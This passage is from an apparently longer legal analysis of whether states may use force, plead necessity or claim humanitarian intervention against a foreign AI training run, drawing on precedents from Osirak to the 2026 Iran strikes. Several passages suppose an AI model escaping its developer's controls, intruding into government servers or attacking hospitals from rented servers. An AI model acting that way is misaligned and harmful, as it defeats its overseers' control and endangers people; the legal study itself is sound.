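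The fourth view would allow that. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the United States claimed a right to act even when the time and place of the enemy's attack remained uncertain. Most states reject this, and the International Court of Justice gave them some support in its 2005 ruling on Uganda's invasion of the Congo. The court declined to decide whether a state may act against an imminent attack, but held that Article 51 does not let states use force to protect wider "perceived security interests".

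*The International Law Implications of Emerging Terminology for AI in the Military Domain* (2025), a paper from the Dutch think tank HCSS, says that states introduced terms such as "pre-emptive self-defence" and "expanded imminence" after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to reshape the law on force. A government that calls a training run an "imminent threat" may also be trying to reshape that law.

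### Two Israeli strikes on reactors

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building near Baghdad. The strike killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. Israel claimed self-defence. It said that Iraq, which considered itself at war with Israel, intended to make nuclear weapons. It also said it had to strike before the reactor started up, because a later attack could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The argument that a state may act in its last window of opportunity appeared thirty years later in Bethlehem's list.

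No member of the Security Council accepted Israel's claim that it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in self-defence. Twelve days after the attack, in June 1981, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. The resolution also noted that Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. The United States voted in favour once the text contained no sanctions. Its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, explained the vote by saying that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means, which left open whether a strike might have been lawful after more diplomacy.

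The delay caused by the Osirak strike is still disputed. Iraq lost a possible source of plutonium and never replaced the reactor. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, found that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the strike and started a secret one afterwards. The strike may have persuaded Saddam Hussein to fund this programme, which inspectors could not see. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

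Israel handled its second strike very differently. On 6 September 2007 it destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert. It did not report the strike to the Security Council, offered no legal case, and did not officially admit the strike until March 2018. Syria also had reasons to keep quiet, and claimed that the building was an unused military site. North Korea, which according to American intelligence had helped to build the site, was among the few governments to condemn the attack.

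In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. Its board referred Syria to the Security Council by 17 votes to 6, with Russia and China against, and the Council did nothing.

Al-Kibar is the best example of a strike that apparently ended a programme, since Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor. This was probably partly luck, because civil war began in 2011 and Islamic State later captured the area. The strike has almost no value as a legal precedent, because states' silence about an attack that nobody had admitted or justified does not mean that they accepted a right to carry it out.

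### Reviving an old authorisation against Iraq

When the United States, Britain and Australia invaded Iraq in March 2003, they did not rest their formal case on preventive self-defence. They claimed that the Security Council had already authorised the war:

1. Resolution 678 of 1990 authorised force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and restore peace and security in the area.
2. Resolution 687 of 1991 set the terms of the ceasefire, including Iraq's disarmament.
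3. Resolution 1441 of November 2002 found that Iraq was still in material breach of those terms and gave it a final chance to comply.
4. Iraq did not comply, so the ceasefire lapsed and the authority to use force revived.

Opponents replied that only the Council could end its own ceasefire. Under Resolution 1441, the Council would meet again to consider any further breach, and the American ambassador had assured the other members that the text contained no "automaticity". The United States, Britain and Spain then sought a second resolution but withdrew it when they lacked the votes and France threatened a veto. This failed attempt made it harder to argue that they already had permission.

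Goldsmith advised the British government on 7 March 2003 that a further resolution was the safest legal course, although he thought a reasonable case could be made for using force against Iraq without one. Annan called the war illegal in 2004, and a Dutch commission of inquiry concluded in 2010 that the UN resolutions had not authorised it.

The war delayed nothing, because the weapons programmes it was meant to stop no longer existed.

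A coalition could not claim to revive an earlier authorisation of force against an AI programme, because the Security Council has never given one. Any future resolution on AI is also less likely to be ambiguous enough to support such a claim. From 2006, the Council's sanctions resolutions on North Korea and Iran specifically cited Article 41, which covers measures short of force. Russia and China would surely want the same wording in any resolution on AI.

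### The strikes on Iran

On 13 June 2025, Israel began twelve days of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, missiles, commanders and scientists. It argued that the two countries were already in an armed conflict, since Iran had fired missiles at Israel in April and October 2024 and backed groups that were fighting it. It also said it had to act before Iran obtained a bomb. The United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June and told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel.

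A state that claims to be already under attack in a continuing conflict does not have to show that an attack is imminent. But this claim justifies only the force needed to end the conflict, and it is not obvious that this included destroying enrichment plants. The argument about a future bomb was easier to challenge, because in March 2025 American intelligence agencies had assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, though it had enough highly enriched uranium for several if the material was enriched further.

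Other governments reacted differently than they had in 1981. The G7 affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, and Germany's chancellor said he saw no reason to criticise the American strikes. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said they had no legal basis. Russia and China condemned the attacks, as did the BRICS group of large emerging economies in July. The United States would have vetoed any repeat of Resolution 487, even if most Council members had wanted one, so the Council's silence is weak evidence of what the law permits.

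A leaked early assessment by the American Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, but in July the Pentagon said it was one to two years, and probably closer to two. The IAEA could not resolve the disagreement because Iran stopped cooperating with it, and inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade.

On 28 February 2026, eight months after the first campaign, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, evidently not content to rely on whatever delay they had achieved in June. American forces called their part Operation Epic Fury. The attacks went far beyond nuclear sites and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The war's effect on the nuclear programme is hard to express in months because it depends on who governs Iran afterwards and whether they conclude that they need a bomb.

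*Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, published by the Center for International Policy, an American think tank, calls the strikes illegal and warns that China, Russia and India could use the same precedent. The warning is reasonable, because the law may slowly shift towards the last-window view if enough powerful states act on it and few others object. But a coalition that relied on the precedent to bomb another country's data centre would make it easier for a rival to justify bombing data centres in the coalition's own states.

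### Applying the conditions to a training run

Lawyers have written little about force against dangerous AI. *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (Opinio Juris, 2025) observes that international lawyers have focused mostly on autonomous weapons and AI targeting, and paid much less attention to systems that could threaten humanity's survival. In September 2026, Koh and Walton's *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* urged a rapid legal effort to regulate AI. A month later, *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, a post on the AI and citizenship law blog Future of Citizenship, directly addressed the use of force against rogue AI. *Article XII* of the draft superintelligence treaty from If Anyone Builds It goes furthest, asserting that self-defence may require pre-emptive action.

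During the 29-day example run, nobody outside the data centre is harmed, so there is no right to strike on the strict view. There is also none on the *Caroline* view, because completing training does not itself begin an attack. If the run breaches a treaty, the breach may justify sanctions or countermeasures, but it does not make the run an armed attack.

Bethlehem's factors give a more mixed result. The harm could be enormous, and the end of the training run may be the last good moment to act, because a finished model is easy to copy and move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive, so no air force could be sure of destroying every copy. The other factors count against a strike. The harm may be years away, experts disagree widely about how likely it is, and there is no continuing pattern of attacks.

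A more basic objection to using the list is that it is meant to help a government judge whether an armed attack is imminent, so it applies only if somebody is planning one. A very large danger is not a substitute for a planned attack. If it were, a state could lawfully bomb a foreign laboratory that was careless with viruses, and hardly any government accepts that.

Necessity would be difficult to show as well. The coalition would have to explain why it could not stop the run by negotiation, by pressure on the company or by cutting off rented computing power. It would also have to show that a strike would achieve something. Suppose aircraft destroyed the cluster halfway through the run, but the developer had saved a copy of the partly trained model elsewhere. Finishing the run on a second cluster a tenth of the size would take about 145 days instead of 14 or 15, so the strike would delay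 the developer by just over four months. The delay could be much longer if the developer had no other chips and an embargo held, so a strike without an embargo makes little sense.

### Attack models, military dominance and loss of control

The purpose of the run affects the analysis more than its size does. *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (Carayannis and Draper, 2022) distinguishes a state that uses superintelligence to fight for world domination from a superintelligence that fights on its own behalf. The law treats these two cases very differently. A state may also want the advantage superintelligence would give it without planning to fight. The table shows when each view would allow force.

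| Programme | Only after an attack | Imminent attack | Last window | Preventive force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model trained for a planned attack | Once the state has used it | When the state is about to use it | Perhaps before training ends, with strong proof of the plan | Yes |
| A bid for military dominance | No | No | No, unless there is also a plan to attack | Yes |
| A run whose developer may lose control | Only after grave harm, and then doubtful | Doubtful | Very doubtful | Yes |

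Suppose first that a government has trained a model to shut down a neighbour's power grid and has decided to use it. The attacker and the intent are clear, and the operation against the grid would be the armed attack if it were serious enough. Large-scale physical destruction would qualify. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, reports that a growing number of states would also count non-physical damage as force if its effects resemble those of conventional weapons, but few say the same of purely economic harm, such as a stock market crash. In Buchan's view, merely planting the model in the neighbour's networks would not be force, though it might be an unlawful threat of force.

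Training this model is like building a missile, which does not by itself give anyone the right to attack the factory. A coalition's case would be strongest if it had orders or recordings showing a decision to strike soon, and if it could not stop the model once training had finished. The orders or recordings would have to come from inside the government.

A bid for dominance is a weaker case for self-defence. The state may hope that its AI systems will make its armed forces unbeatable, but it has not decided to attack anyone. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice said that no rule limits a state's level of armament unless the state has accepted one. States have often gone to war because they feared a neighbour's growing strength, but that fear has been a poor legal excuse since at least 1625, when the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius rejected it. A rival may reply that superintelligence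 is different because a state that had it could win before anyone could defend themselves. If that is true, waiting for an armed attack might amount to surrender. But the claim is a forecast about technology that each side could make about the other, and if it justified force, two governments that both accepted it would each have a right to bomb the other first.

Many supporters of a training limit worry most about developers losing control of a model, but this is the danger against which force is hardest to justify as self-defence. Before the model escapes there is no attack, and the developer may sincerely be trying to prevent one. If the model escapes and wrecks foreign hospitals or power stations, there may still be no attacker in the legal sense.

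Buchan examines the related problem of a state that deploys an AI system which does violent harm the state never intended. Most of the scholars he discusses think that a state breaks the ban on force only if it acts intentionally, but they differ on what it must intend. For some, the state must have meant to hit that target. For others, it must have meant to use force against that country, or against anyone at all. A state would meet none of these tests if its spying program unexpectedly destroyed a foreign power station. Buchan argues that the ban does not require intent, so the state would be responsible for the result.

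Buchan's argument is attractive, because without it governments could escape the ban on force by using systems they did not understand. But it would be of limited help to a coalition. A breach of the ban is not always an armed attack, and the judges in *Oil Platforms* seemed to care about what Iran had meant to hit. Buchan is also writing about systems that a state deploys abroad, and a private company's training run is different until the state has some part in it.

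Whether the harm is attributable to a state depends on who ran the system. The conduct of an army or any other state organ counts as the state's own, as Albader (2023) explains, and so does the conduct of people acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. A company that trains a model for its own commercial reasons normally falls outside these rules. Even where the conduct counts as its own, a state might plead *force majeure*, an irresistible or unforeseen event that made it impossible to comply with its obligations. It could not do so if it had knowingly accepted the risk, which would be hard to deny after repeated warnings.

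News in September 2026 that an OpenAI model had got into Australian government servers provided a real example of this problem. Alpert writes in *US v China* that it raised the prospect of AI systems committing hostile acts with no political decision behind them. Nobody could plausibly call such a break-in an armed attack. But if a similar intrusion caused many deaths, Australia would want to know whether it could lawfully destroy the machines running the model.

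A coalition might rely on the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, which holds that a state may defend itself against an armed group abroad if the government there cannot or will not stop the group. The United States and several allies used this argument to justify bombing Islamic State in Syria from 2014 without the Syrian government's consent. Many governments reject the doctrine, and its supporters developed it for groups of people with hostile aims. It might cover an escaped AI model that was carrying out a continuing attack from identifiable servers. Even then, the host government would probably want the attack stopped too, so asking it to switch off the servers would usually make bombing unnecessary. The doctrine gives even less support for a strike on a training run that has not finished.

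A supporter of force could reply that the Charter's drafters did not foresee a technology that might kill everyone without anyone intending it. That may be a good reason to change the law or agree on new powers in a treaty, but it does not show that Article 51 already contains those powers.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

Even if the coalition had a right to use force, it would have to obey the law of armed conflict, which binds aggressor and victim alike and applies from the first attack. Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 show how these rules work.

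On 1 March Iranian drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. The strikes started fires and cut the power, and the firefighting caused further damage. A third site, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, apparently by a drone that landed nearby. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and service was still disrupted ten days later. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March.

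A data centre is a lawful target only if it is a military objective. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and attacking it must offer a definite military advantage at the time. For a commercial site, this usually depends on how the armed forces use it now or will use it later. The servers in the targeted building must themselves serve the military, so a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough. If in doubt, the attacker must treat the building as civilian.

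Iranian state television said the aim of the attacks was to identify the centres' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Just Security points out that an attacker has to establish such a role before it strikes. There was no public evidence that any army was using the three sites, and Moffet and Travers consider the Iranian attacks likely war crimes. They had too little information to judge the strikes on Tehran, but warned that these might be unlawful too.

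Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. Once a building's military use meets the test for a military objective, the whole building becomes one, but lawyers disagree about what the attacker must then take into account. The United States and Israel do not count damage to the civilian parts of such a building when judging whether the harm is excessive. The International Committee of the Red Cross does, and would also expect the attacker to use a cyber operation or hit only the military servers if that were feasible. Moffet and Travers go further, arguing that bombing a shared data centre may be indiscriminate because a bomb cannot hit only particular servers, and that governments should keep military and civilian computing in separate buildings.

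A cluster that is training or updating a military model during a war can be a lawful target, but according to Just Security, one that trained such a model in the past is not, unless the armed forces still use the cluster or plan to. The right to bomb it may therefore end when the training does, even though the model is then most useful to the enemy. If copies of the model are kept elsewhere, a strike also brings less military advantage, so the attacker may lawfully cause less civilian harm.

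If a civilian company runs the cluster and the coalition fears only that the company will lose control of its AI, the cluster contributes nothing to military action, however dangerous it is. It therefore remains a civilian object, and its engineers are civilians. The coalition could persuade itself that Article 51 allowed a strike and still have no lawful target.

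## Necessity and humanitarian intervention as justifications

A coalition that has no right of self-defence can try two other arguments, necessity and humanitarian intervention. Necessity is a narrow excuse in the law of state responsibility for breaking a legal duty in order to avert a grave and imminent peril. Courts accept that this excuse exists, but it probably cannot excuse bombing. Humanitarian intervention is the claim that states may use force, including bombing, without the Security Council's permission to save people from mass killing. Most states deny that this is lawful.

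### The conditions for necessity

Under Article 25 of the 2001 Articles on state responsibility, a state can plead necessity only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Its act protects an essential interest, which may be its own or that of the international community as a whole.
- A grave and imminent peril threatens that interest.
- The act is the only way to protect it.
- The act does not seriously harm an essential interest of the states whose rights it breaches, or of the international community.
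- The state did not contribute to the situation.

The duty that the state breaks must also leave room for the plea. Some treaties on armed conflict, for example, exclude it.

Unlike a countermeasure, necessity does not require the target to have done anything wrong, so it could help justify action against a training run in a country outside the treaty, where the coalition has no breach to cite.

The International Law Commission (2007) explains in its commentary on the Articles that the excuse lasts only as long as the peril, and that the state may have to pay for the losses it caused. A coalition that stopped the example run for its full 29 days would deprive the developer of about 70 million chip-hours, worth about $140 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. An offer to pay this would cost the coalition little and might help convince other governments that it was not just trying to hurt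 a competitor.

### The Danube dams and the West Bank wall

In 1977, Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work on its part in 1989, claiming that the project endangered Budapest's drinking water and the river's wetlands, and pleaded necessity in the dispute that followed. In 1997, the International Court of Justice accepted that customary law recognises necessity and that Hungary had an essential interest in its natural environment, but found that Hungary had failed to meet three of the other conditions.

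The judges found that the dangers were long-term and uncertain. A committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had said in June 1989 that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of monitoring. Hungary could also have protected itself in other ways, for example by adding gravel to the river to offset erosion or by purifying river water for Budapest. Purification would clearly have cost more, but the judges did not accept that as an excuse. Finally, Hungary had helped bring about the situation. It had signed the treaty after many scientific studies, asked in February 1989 for the work to go faster, and suspended the work three months later.

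The International Court of Justice applied the "only way" condition again in 2004, when the General Assembly asked about the barrier Israel was building in the West Bank. In *Legal Consequences of the Construction of a Wall in the OPT* (the Occupied Palestinian Territory), the court acknowledged that Israel faced deadly attacks on its civilians and had a duty to protect them, but it was not convinced that a wall along the chosen route was the only way to do so. Even a real and present danger therefore does not excuse every response a government might choose.

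A coalition acting against a training run would have to show that no lawful measure could stop it. The International Law Commission counts cooperation through international organisations among the alternatives a state must consider. A veto helps the coalition's case because it blocks the most obvious alternative, but direct talks with the developer's government would still be possible.

The rule against contributing to the situation may be harder to satisfy. It excludes only states whose contribution was substantial, but that could well include a government whose companies supplied the chips or whose developers started the race. A country with no AI industry would have a better claim to necessity but would be less able to act against the run.

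The judges in the wall case also left open whether a state can plead necessity when it breaks a treaty that has its own emergency exceptions. A coalition whose chip embargo did not qualify for the World Trade Organization's security exception might therefore be unable to plead necessity either.

### Whether a contested risk is an imminent peril

A coalition invoking necessity to stop a training run that might produce an uncontrollable model would face the same problem as Hungary. The International Court of Justice held that "the mere apprehension of a possible 'peril'" is not enough, and that a distant peril can count as imminent only if it is certain and inevitable. The coalition would fail this test, since hardly anyone claims that one particular run is certain to cause a disaster.

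The International Law Commission is less strict. It recognises that experts will often disagree about dangers to the environment or the safety of large structures. It accepts that some uncertainty does not rule out the plea if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. A coalition could argue that a peril is a risk, so it has to prove that the risk exists, not that the disaster will happen. If engineers found that a foreign dam had a 5 per cent chance of bursting this month, the government downstream would surely call that a grave and imminent peril, even though the dam would probably hold.

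However, the engineers could measure the cracks in the dam, while estimates of AI risk rest largely on judgement. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent gave about a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Some thought the chance was negligible, while more than a third put it at 10 per cent or higher.

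The survey also asked about advanced AI in general, so its results are weak evidence about a single training run of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that xAI used several times that amount to train Grok 4, and the model's release in 2025 did not cause a catastrophe. The coalition therefore cannot establish the peril from the size of a run alone. It would need evidence about the particular model, such as tests in which an earlier version escaped its controls, or warnings from the developer's safety staff.

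The judges in the Danube case treated the existence of a peril as a separate question from its gravity. Some people would say that even a tiny probability is enough when the possible harm is so large, since a 0.1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an average loss of eight million lives. But there is a good reason to keep the two questions separate. If a large enough disaster made up for weak evidence, a government could excuse almost any breach by naming a catastrophe and assigning it a small probability that nobody could disprove.

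Lawyers have considered a similar problem when planning how to stop an asteroid. Legal experts advising the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (2021), a forum of space agencies, concluded that the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in space, even to deflect an asteroid. Necessity might excuse such an explosion, but only if the threat were "clearly and objectively established" and there were no other way to deal with it. *Reacting to Near-Earth Object Impact*, a conference paper, suggests that measures may be justified if an impact is "more than likely". If that means a probability above 50 per cent, a coalition could rarely meet the equivalent test for an AI training run.

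A lower threshold would bring more false alarms. In February 2025 astronomers put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 3 per cent. Within days, further observations had reduced the estimate almost to zero. Unlike astronomers calculating the odds of an impact, AI researchers have no agreed method for estimating the danger of a training run.

The asteroid experts also note that a state that supports a mission gives up its own right to complain that the mission was unlawful, although a state that stays silent does not. A coalition could therefore seek consent, before acting, from every country whose treaty rights or territory it expected to affect. This would leave fewer states with a right to complain, but the one running the programme would presumably still be among them.

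### Why necessity does not excuse an attack

Under Article 26 of the same Articles, no excuse, including necessity, applies to the breach of a peremptory norm. The International Law Commission lists the prohibition of aggression among these norms. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes bombing another state's territory, so most lawyers would conclude that a coalition cannot plead necessity for a strike on a data centre.

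A coalition might argue that a single strike on an empty building was a lesser use of force, to which Article 26 does not apply, because the Assembly's definition lets the Security Council decide that an incident was not serious enough to be aggression. But the Commission also says that Article 25 is not meant for conduct that other rules already regulate, and gives the use of force as its main example. The UN Charter has its own exceptions for self-defence and Council authorisation, and adding necessity as a third would make its limits on force much weaker.

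A coalition might cite Britain's bombing of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker, in March 1967. The ship had run aground outside British waters and was spilling oil that threatened the Cornish coast. After other measures failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. But the wreck was not on another state's territory, and the oil was plainly visible. Britain also offered no legal justification. States later agreed a treaty for such emergencies.

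### Lesser breaches that the plea might excuse

Unlike a countermeasure, which only puts pressure on a government, an act of necessity has to avert the danger itself. The table applies this test to measures a coalition might consider. The final column is a rough judgement, since no court has decided a comparable case.

| Measure | Duty it might break | Would it avert the danger? | Prospects for the plea |
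|---|---|---|---|
| Banning the state's airlines | An aviation treaty | No, it only adds pressure | Very poor |
| Seizing chips from a foreign ship | The flag state's authority over its ships | Perhaps, but building the cluster would still take months | Poor while other controls are available |
| Ordering a cloud company to stop the run | A trade agreement, if it protects the service | Yes, at least for a while | Fair, with strong evidence about the model |
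| Disrupting the run by a cyber operation | The host state's sovereignty | Possibly, though the developer may have saved a copy | Poor to fair |
| Shutting down an escaped model on a third country's servers | The third country's sovereignty | Yes, if there are no other copies | Best |
| Bombing the data centre | The ban on force | Possibly | None, on the usual view |

In 1995 Canada seized a Spanish trawler, the *Estai*, on the high seas because it believed that overfishing threatened the stocks off its coast. Spain and the European Union protested. Canada settled the dispute with the EU by releasing the ship and agreeing to stop applying its rules to Spanish and Portuguese vessels, and the International Court of Justice held that it had no jurisdiction. Neither side gave up its legal position, so the case does not show whether a plea of necessity would have succeeded.

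Several governments accept that states can plead necessity for cyber operations. CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*, from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, collects the views of eight. Norway thinks that a state under cyberattack may sometimes act against infrastructure in a third country to disrupt the attack, even if this violates that country's sovereignty. Germany and the Netherlands accept that a state may act before it knows who is responsible. The Dutch government's examples of a sufficiently serious danger include a near-total loss of internet access and severe shocks to financial markets. France insists that the measures be peaceful, and Sweden expects the plea to succeed only rarely.

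These positions fit the case of an AI model that has escaped its developer's control and is attacking hospitals from rented servers abroad. Self-defence is a doubtful justification because there may be no state behind the attack, but necessity does not require one. The peril would be visible, and shutting down a few servers would probably not harm the host country's essential interests. The coalition would normally have to ask the host government to shut them down first, but it could act if that government refused or could not respond in time.

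Governments could also abuse an excuse as broad as necessity. *"Hacking Back" by States and the Uneasy Place*, an article on cyber emergencies, argues that the customary doctrine of necessity creates a problem for the rule of law, and explores setting out an emergency regime in a treaty instead. For AI, a treaty could specify which emergencies justify entering foreign systems, whom a state must notify, and when it must leave. Countries that accepted these terms would have less reason to argue about necessity after an emergency.

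### Kosovo

If necessity cannot excuse force, a coalition might claim a humanitarian right to use it. The leading precedent is NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia from 24 March to 10 June 1999. Yugoslav and Serbian forces were fighting ethnic Albanian rebels in the Serbian province of Kosovo and driving civilians from their homes. In September 1998 the Security Council called the situation a threat to peace and demanded a ceasefire, but it did not authorise force. Russia and China were expected to veto any resolution that did, so NATO governments never put one to a vote. NATO began bombing after peace talks in France failed.

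On 26 March the Council voted on a resolution that called the bombing a flagrant violation of the Charter and demanded an immediate end to it. Only China, Namibia and Russia voted in favour, and the other twelve voted against. Three of the twelve were NATO members that could have vetoed the text anyway. But seven, including Brazil and Malaysia, were outside the alliance, so the result showed some sympathy for the campaign, although it did not make the bombing lawful. India's ambassador told the Council that representatives of half of humanity had already disagreed with NATO's action.

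Most NATO governments avoided claiming a general right to intervene. Britain called the bombing an exceptional measure to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe. When Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members at the International Court of Justice, Belgium argued that humanitarian intervention was lawful and pleaded necessity as a fallback. The court dismissed all ten cases for lack of jurisdiction and never ruled on either argument.

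The Independent International Commission on Kosovo, set up on Sweden's initiative, reported in 2000 that the campaign was "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Council had not approved it, but the commission considered it legitimate because diplomatic options had run out and the campaign freed most of Kosovo's people from Serbian oppression.

The bombing also had serious consequences. Yugoslav forces drove hundreds of thousands of ethnic Albanians out of Kosovo during it, although most returned soon after it ended. Human Rights Watch estimated that NATO killed about 500 civilians. In May an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States blamed faulty information about the target. A similar error during a strike on a data centre could bring a permanent member into the conflict.

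"Illegal but legitimate" is a moral judgement, which gives the next coalition no legal right to act. It may still influence how other governments respond, for example by making them less willing to impose sanctions. A coalition that wanted the same leniency for stopping an AI programme would have to persuade other governments that its reasons were as good as NATO's.

### The 2001 criteria and the narrower UN text

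Canada set up the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty in 2000 to find a more acceptable basis for humanitarian intervention. In *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), the commission argued that sovereignty includes a duty to protect the population, and that other states may have to act when a government fails to do so. It proposed six criteria for military intervention: just cause, right intention, last resort, proportional means, reasonable prospects and right authority.

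Two parts of the 2001 report seem promising for a coalition trying to stop an AI programme. The commission would have allowed force before any killing began if there was clear evidence that large-scale killing was likely. It would also have allowed force in overwhelming natural or environmental catastrophes that a government could not or would not deal with. A coalition could compare a loss of control over AI to such a catastrophe, but it would still need clear evidence that many people were likely to die.

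The commission wanted interveners to ask the Security Council first. If the Council rejected the request or took too long, interveners could turn to the General Assembly or a regional organisation. The commission also asked the permanent members not to use their veto to block humanitarian action that had majority support, unless their vital interests were at stake.

World leaders accepted a much narrower version of the responsibility to protect at the UN summit of September 2005. They limited it to genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Any collective use of force would go through the Security Council, case by case, when peaceful means were inadequate and a government was "manifestly failing" to protect its people. They did not adopt the six criteria or the proposed restraint on the veto, so the text they adopted gives a coalition no authority to act once the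 Council is blocked.

### Libya and the loss of trust

In March 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's forces were advancing on rebel-held Benghazi, and he had threatened to show the city's defenders no mercy. The Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, except an occupation. Ten members voted in favour, while Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. NATO-led air forces stopped the advance but went on bombing for seven months, until rebels had overthrown the government and killed Gaddafi.

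Russia, China and others said that the intervening states had turned a mandate to protect civilians into one for regime change. Brazil proposed that the Council more closely supervise any force it authorised. In 2016 the British House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee similarly concluded that the operation's aims had changed, and found that the government had failed to recognise that the threat to civilians was overstated.

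The criticism affected later decisions. When Russia and China vetoed a resolution on Syria in October 2011, Russia's ambassador cited Libya. A coalition that asks the Council for limited powers over an AI programme should expect Russia and China to suspect that it will exceed them. It could reduce this suspicion a little by asking for permission that expires after a few weeks and covers only named facilities.

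Libya has another disadvantage as a precedent for stopping dangerous programmes. Gaddafi had given up his nuclear programme in 2003, and North Korea's government said in 2011 that his fate showed why a country should not disarm. If governments think a powerful AI system would protect them from being overthrown, such interventions give them a reason to build one.

### Britain's case for the 2018 strikes on Syria

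Britain is one of the few countries that openly claim a right of humanitarian intervention without the Council's approval. On 14 April 2018 it joined the United States and France in bombing three sites connected with Syria's chemical weapons programme, a week after the attack on Douma. The British government published a legal statement with three conditions:

1. There is convincing evidence, "generally accepted by the international community as a whole", of extreme humanitarian distress that requires urgent relief.
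2. It is objectively clear that there is no practicable alternative to force if lives are to be saved.
3. The force is necessary and proportionate to the aim of relieving suffering, and strictly limited in time and scope to that aim.

These strikes are perhaps a closer match than Kosovo for an attack on an AI programme, because they targeted the facilities behind a weapon. But the government's justification relied on suffering that the weapon had already caused. By 2018 investigators had blamed Syrian forces for several chemical attacks, and the war had killed hundreds of thousands of people. A coalition could make a similar claim about a data centre controlling autonomous drones that a government was using to massacre civilians, but not about an unfinished model that had harmed nobody.

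Britain's legal argument did not win wide agreement, even with so much visible suffering. A Russian resolution condemning the strikes received only three votes in the Council, but few of the governments that refused to condemn the strikes endorsed the British doctrine. In an opinion for the Labour Party's deputy leader, the Oxford law professor Dapo Akande concluded that the strikes were unlawful. Britain had also acted before international inspectors could examine the site in Douma, so it was hard to say that the whole international community accepted the evidence about the attack there.

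### The objection of non-aligned states

In April 2000 the Group of 77, then a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, rejected "the so-called 'right' of humanitarian intervention" as having no legal basis. The Non-Aligned Movement took the same position. Many of their members are former colonies, and they expect powerful states to choose where such a right applies and to exempt themselves and their friends.

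Russia has since given them more reason to worry by claiming to be preventing genocide when it sent troops into Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2022. In March 2022 the International Court of Justice said it had seen no evidence for the claim about Ukraine, and doubted that the Genocide Convention allows one state to use force on another's territory to prevent genocide.

A false claim about AI might be harder to expose than a false claim of atrocities, because journalists and inspectors can look for graves or refugees but cannot easily test a forecast about what an unfinished model would do. A right to prevent AI catastrophes would also mostly benefit countries with advanced armed forces and intelligence services, several of which have leading AI developers. States that objected to humanitarian intervention would probably object to this right too, and without their acceptance it is unlikely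 to become customary law.

### Testing the criteria against an AI programme

The table combines the 2001 criteria with the main additions from the 2005 text and the British conditions.

| Criterion | What it required | Does it carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just cause (2001) | Large-scale killing or ethnic cleansing, under way or clearly likely | Only with strong evidence of coming deaths | Experts dispute whether a training run will kill anyone |
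| One of four crimes (2005) | Genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing or crimes against humanity | For some uses of AI weapons, but not for training alone | Training a model is none of these crimes |
| Accepted evidence of suffering (Britain, 2018) | Extreme distress on a large scale that needs urgent relief | Not for a training run | There is no visible, ongoing mass suffering |
| Right intention (2001) | The main purpose is to stop or prevent suffering | With difficulty | Coalition members may run rival programmes and gain from the attack |
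| Last resort (2001 and Britain) | Good reason to believe that peaceful measures would fail | Yes, with a shorter timetable | A run may finish before sanctions take effect |
| Proportional means (2001 and Britain) | The least force needed | Yes, with a different comparison | Almost any attack looks small beside human extinction |
| Reasonable prospects (2001) | A fair chance of success, without making matters worse | Yes, but it is harder to meet | Copies of the model may survive, and the target may retaliate |
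| Right authority (2001 and 2005) | A request to the Council first in 2001, and its approval in 2005 | The 2001 version does | The 2005 version lets a veto decide the matter |

The 2001 commission did not require a coalition to try every peaceful measure before using force, as long as it had reasonable grounds for believing that the untried measures would have failed. A coalition could therefore meet the last-resort requirement even when a run lasts only 29 days. It should still take steps that need only hours or days, such as asking the government to pause the run and offering to send inspectors. If the government accepted a pause, there would no longer be a case for force, whereas a refusal would strengthen that case.

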